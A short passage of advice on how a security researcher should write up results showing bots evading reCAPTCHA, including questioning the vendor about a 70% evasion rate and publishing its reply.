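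The vendor can use the untrained bot's result to decide what to correct. If that bot gets in nearly as often as the trained one, correcting only for trained mouse movements would leave most of the weakness in place.

In the report, the researcher should also ask the vendor a specific question, such as whether it considers a 70% evasion rate acceptable at the default threshold and, if not, when to repeat the test. A vendor asked only whether a bot can evade reCAPTCHA can easily answer that every classifier makes mistakes. The researcher should publish the vendor's reply, or the lack of one, in the paper so that clients can consider it when deciding how far to rely on the score.
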